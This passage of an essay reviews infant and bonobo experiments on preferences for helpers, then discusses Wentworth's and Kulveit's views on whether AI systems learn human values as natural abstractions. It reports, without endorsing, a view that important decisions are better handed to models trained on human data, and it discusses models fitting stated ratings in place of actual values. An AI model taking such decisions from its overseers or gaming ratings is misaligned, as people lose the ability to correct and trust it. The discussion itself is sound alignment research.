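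Some infants may still have a preference for helpers that this test missed. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* found that slightly older infants looked more at helpers, though they did not reliably evaluate characters that behaved inconsistently. But the 2007 result can no longer support the claim that six-month-olds strongly prefer helpers.

#### What infants infer from help

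A preference also provides little evidence about the variable it is based on. An infant who likes a helper might think that the helper is kind in general, or only that it cares about the one it helped. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (Pepe, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities with 14- and 15-month-olds in four experiments of 52 infants each.

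In the first study, infants watched one character help a yellow ball push a boulder up a hill while another hindered it. In a later scene, a wall blocked the ball's way. The infants looked for an average of 20.9 seconds when the character that had hindered the ball moved the wall, and 17.2 seconds when the one that had helped moved it. They seemed to expect the helper to keep helping.

The second experiment replaced the ball with a new character in the later scene. The infants looked for about the same time whichever character helped (19.4 and 19.6 seconds), and the difference between the two experiments was statistically significant. If the infants had judged the helper to be kind in general, they should have expected it to help the newcomer too.

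A third experiment is harder to interpret. The helper could help either its old partner or a newcomer, and the infants did not look reliably longer at either choice. Pepe and colleagues suggest that both choices interested the infants because each revealed whom the helper cared about more. In the fourth experiment, the helper consistently put some characters ahead of others, and Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants can infer how much the helper cares about each one.

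If infants represent who cares about whom, they have a variable that matters a great deal to people. This variable differs from moral goodness, which adults also attribute to people who help strangers. A researcher who saw only that infants and adults both liked the helper could easily conclude that they shared a moral concept.

#### Bonobos that favoured the hinderer

In *Bonobos Prefer Individuals that Hinder Others over Those that Help*, Krupenye and Hare (2018) showed 24 bonobos a cartoon version of the hill. Each bonobo then chose between paper cutouts of the two characters, placed on equal pieces of apple. The bonobos chose the hinderer 62.5% of the time. Eleven chose the hinderer on most trials, and only two chose the helper on most trials.

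When the thing on the hill was an eyeless circle that never moved by itself, they chose the character that pushed it down only 43.8% of the time, not reliably different from chance. So their preference for the hinderer was probably not just a response to downward motion. The preference was statistically significant only in adults.

In a second experiment, a person dropped a toy, a helper tried to return it, and a hinderer snatched it away. The 22 bonobos showed no reliable preference overall, but the 14 adults went to the hinderer 60.7% of the time (p = 0.047).

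The third experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Eighteen adult bonobos first each chose four times between two people who had not yet helped or hindered anyone. If a bonobo chose one person more often, that person then played the helper. After watching the scene with the toy, ten bonobos chose the hinderer more often than before, and three less often.

But an animal that chooses at random will often favour one person over four trials, and is unlikely to favour the same person as strongly over the next four. If all the choices were random, the binomial formula gives each bonobo a 58% chance of shifting towards the hinderer and a 15% chance of shifting away. For 18 bonobos, that means about ten shifts towards the hinderer and three away, which is what Krupenye and Hare found. The evidence for the preference therefore comes from the first two experiments.

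Krupenye and Hare think bonobos are attracted to dominant individuals, who make valuable allies. In a fourth experiment, one cartoon shape repeatedly pushed another out of a central spot, and bonobos chose the dominant shape 60.4% of the time. When the same movements were separated in time, so that neither shape seemed to displace the other, the bonobos had no reliable preference.

This explanation is plausible, but it makes the experiments a less clear example of a shared variable. A bonobo could favour the hinderer because the hinderer got its own way, without representing the other character as a helper. Adult humans and bonobos would then be responding to different variables in the same cartoon. Experimenters could test this by showing bonobos a dominant helper and a subordinate hinderer. Bonobos that cared only about dominance should choose the helper.

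Preferences for helpers vary among other species, so the results do not divide simply into humans and other animals. In *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer*, Hirel, Meunier and colleagues (2025) showed 12 monkeys the cartoons used with bonobos. The monkeys chose the helper on 26 trials and the hinderer on 22, but they watched the videos only about 40% of the time and may have missed much of the story. Hirel and colleagues also review experiments in which chimpanzees, orangutans and horses preferred a generous person to a selfish one, and capuchin monkeys avoided people who refused to help. As with the chicks that chose between five and nine items, an animal that shows no preference may still have noticed the difference.

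### The case for finding human values in a predictive model

Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that a machine trained only to predict the world might come to represent human values themselves, as well as the variables they depend on. In his example, a complete simulation of every molecule in a person could predict everything the person did, so it would contain the person's values somewhere, but nobody could locate them. A model therefore needs to represent values simply enough for people, or a later stage of training, to find and use them.

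Neural networks have simple representations of some complicated things. For example, a single unit, or a single direction in the activity of a few units, may respond to trees. Wentworth takes this as a sign that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a compact summary of the molecules that make up a tree.

Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way as "tree", and that a person's values are part of the summary of a person, much as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree. He responds to the objection that human values are too haphazard a product of evolution to have such a summary by saying that trees are a haphazard product of evolution too.

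He was far less confident that a system would go on to pursue those values:

| Claim | Wentworth's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| A broad class of predictive systems will represent human values simply | About 70% |
| If so, further training will make a system pursue them | 10–20% |
| The whole path works in the short term | About 10% |
| The whole path works in the long term | Perhaps half of that |

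The first two estimates multiply to between 7% and 14%, which is consistent with the third. The second is low because people can only train a system on imperfect evidence of what they want, such as their ratings of its answers. This evidence has to be accurate enough that human values help the system predict it, but too noisy for the system to learn exactly how people produce it. Wentworth accepts that there may be no data that meets both conditions. A system that can represent what people value can probably also represent what they say they value, which would usually predict their ratings better.

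In late 2021, Wentworth commented that his 70% estimate had been for the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the claim that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions. By then he put the two together at 85% or more. He was less sure that values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. The claim about inputs is narrower than the one in the 2020 essay, which was about values themselves, and is much closer to premise 5.

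The narrower claim is also easier to defend. The comparison between values and branching patterns is weak because a tree's branches are visible, whereas a person's values must be inferred from behaviour that also depends on beliefs, habits and opportunities. A model could predict people well with a single variable that combined values with these other influences. Separate variables for the friend, the food and the dog would be more useful, because they affect many things besides people's choices.

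### Whether moral concepts are natural or only convergent

Kulveit discusses moral concepts in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* using the example of Claude Opus 3, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. Some people believe it learned a fairly general concept of good in training, possibly a natural one. If they are right, a sufficiently capable learner trained on human data should arrive close to goodness, and it would be safer to hand important decisions to such systems. Withholding those decisions could even be risky, if people retrained the systems to serve narrower interests.

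Kulveit worries that only learners with similar data and training may share the concept. People and models could then agree about nearly every ordinary case and still disagree about cases neither has met. The disagreement might appear only when something searches for it, as with the image classifiers that mistake a slightly altered apple for a toaster. He says he doesn't know which view is right.

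A simple model shows why a search makes this worse. Suppose a machine gives each plan a score m = g + e, where g is how good people would judge the plan to be after full reflection and e is the machine's error. Choosing the plan with the highest m favours plans with a high e as well as those with a high g. If g and e are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, and e has half the standard deviation of g, about a fifth of the winning score will be error on average. The winner still gets better by human standards as the machine considers more plans. But if extreme values of e are far more common than a bell curve allows, the winning score can come almost entirely from error once the machine considers enough plans.

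Readers of Kulveit's essay disagreed about where the concept of good comes from. One argued that human moral instincts are adaptations to living as intelligent primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If so, human cultures might share the concept, but intelligent aliens that lived like ants might not. Another replied that instincts and concepts are separate, since people have concepts of complete egoism and complete altruism without living by either. On this view, preferences are again separate from variables, so an ant-like alien could understand fairness between strangers, if only to predict humans, without wanting to practise it.

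Kulveit's and Wentworth's views suggest different uses for the experiments with chicks and infants, though neither bases his arguments on them. For Wentworth, the core systems would be early examples of natural inputs to values, and a more capable learner should find many more. Kulveit also expects a wide range of learners to represent bodies in space. But he thinks higher-level abstractions probably depend on lower-level ones, as a shark's shape depends on its spine, though snakes and hummingbirds also have spines and look very different from sharks. Carey's examples suggest that concepts can work in much the same way, since children need both core knowledge and a list of number words to learn to count.

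Researchers could test how well a model's concept of fairness holds up when it is used to search through many options. They could ask a model to generate many ways of dividing some goods and pick the fairest, then have people from several societies judge its choice. If people approved of the winner from a million candidates as often as the winner from ten, the model's concept would be robust, at least in this setting. If their approval fell as the search grew, Kulveit's worry would be justified. A good result would not show that fairness is a natural abstraction, because the model would have learned about it from people, but the model's concept might still be good enough for someone who wants a machine to divide things fairly.
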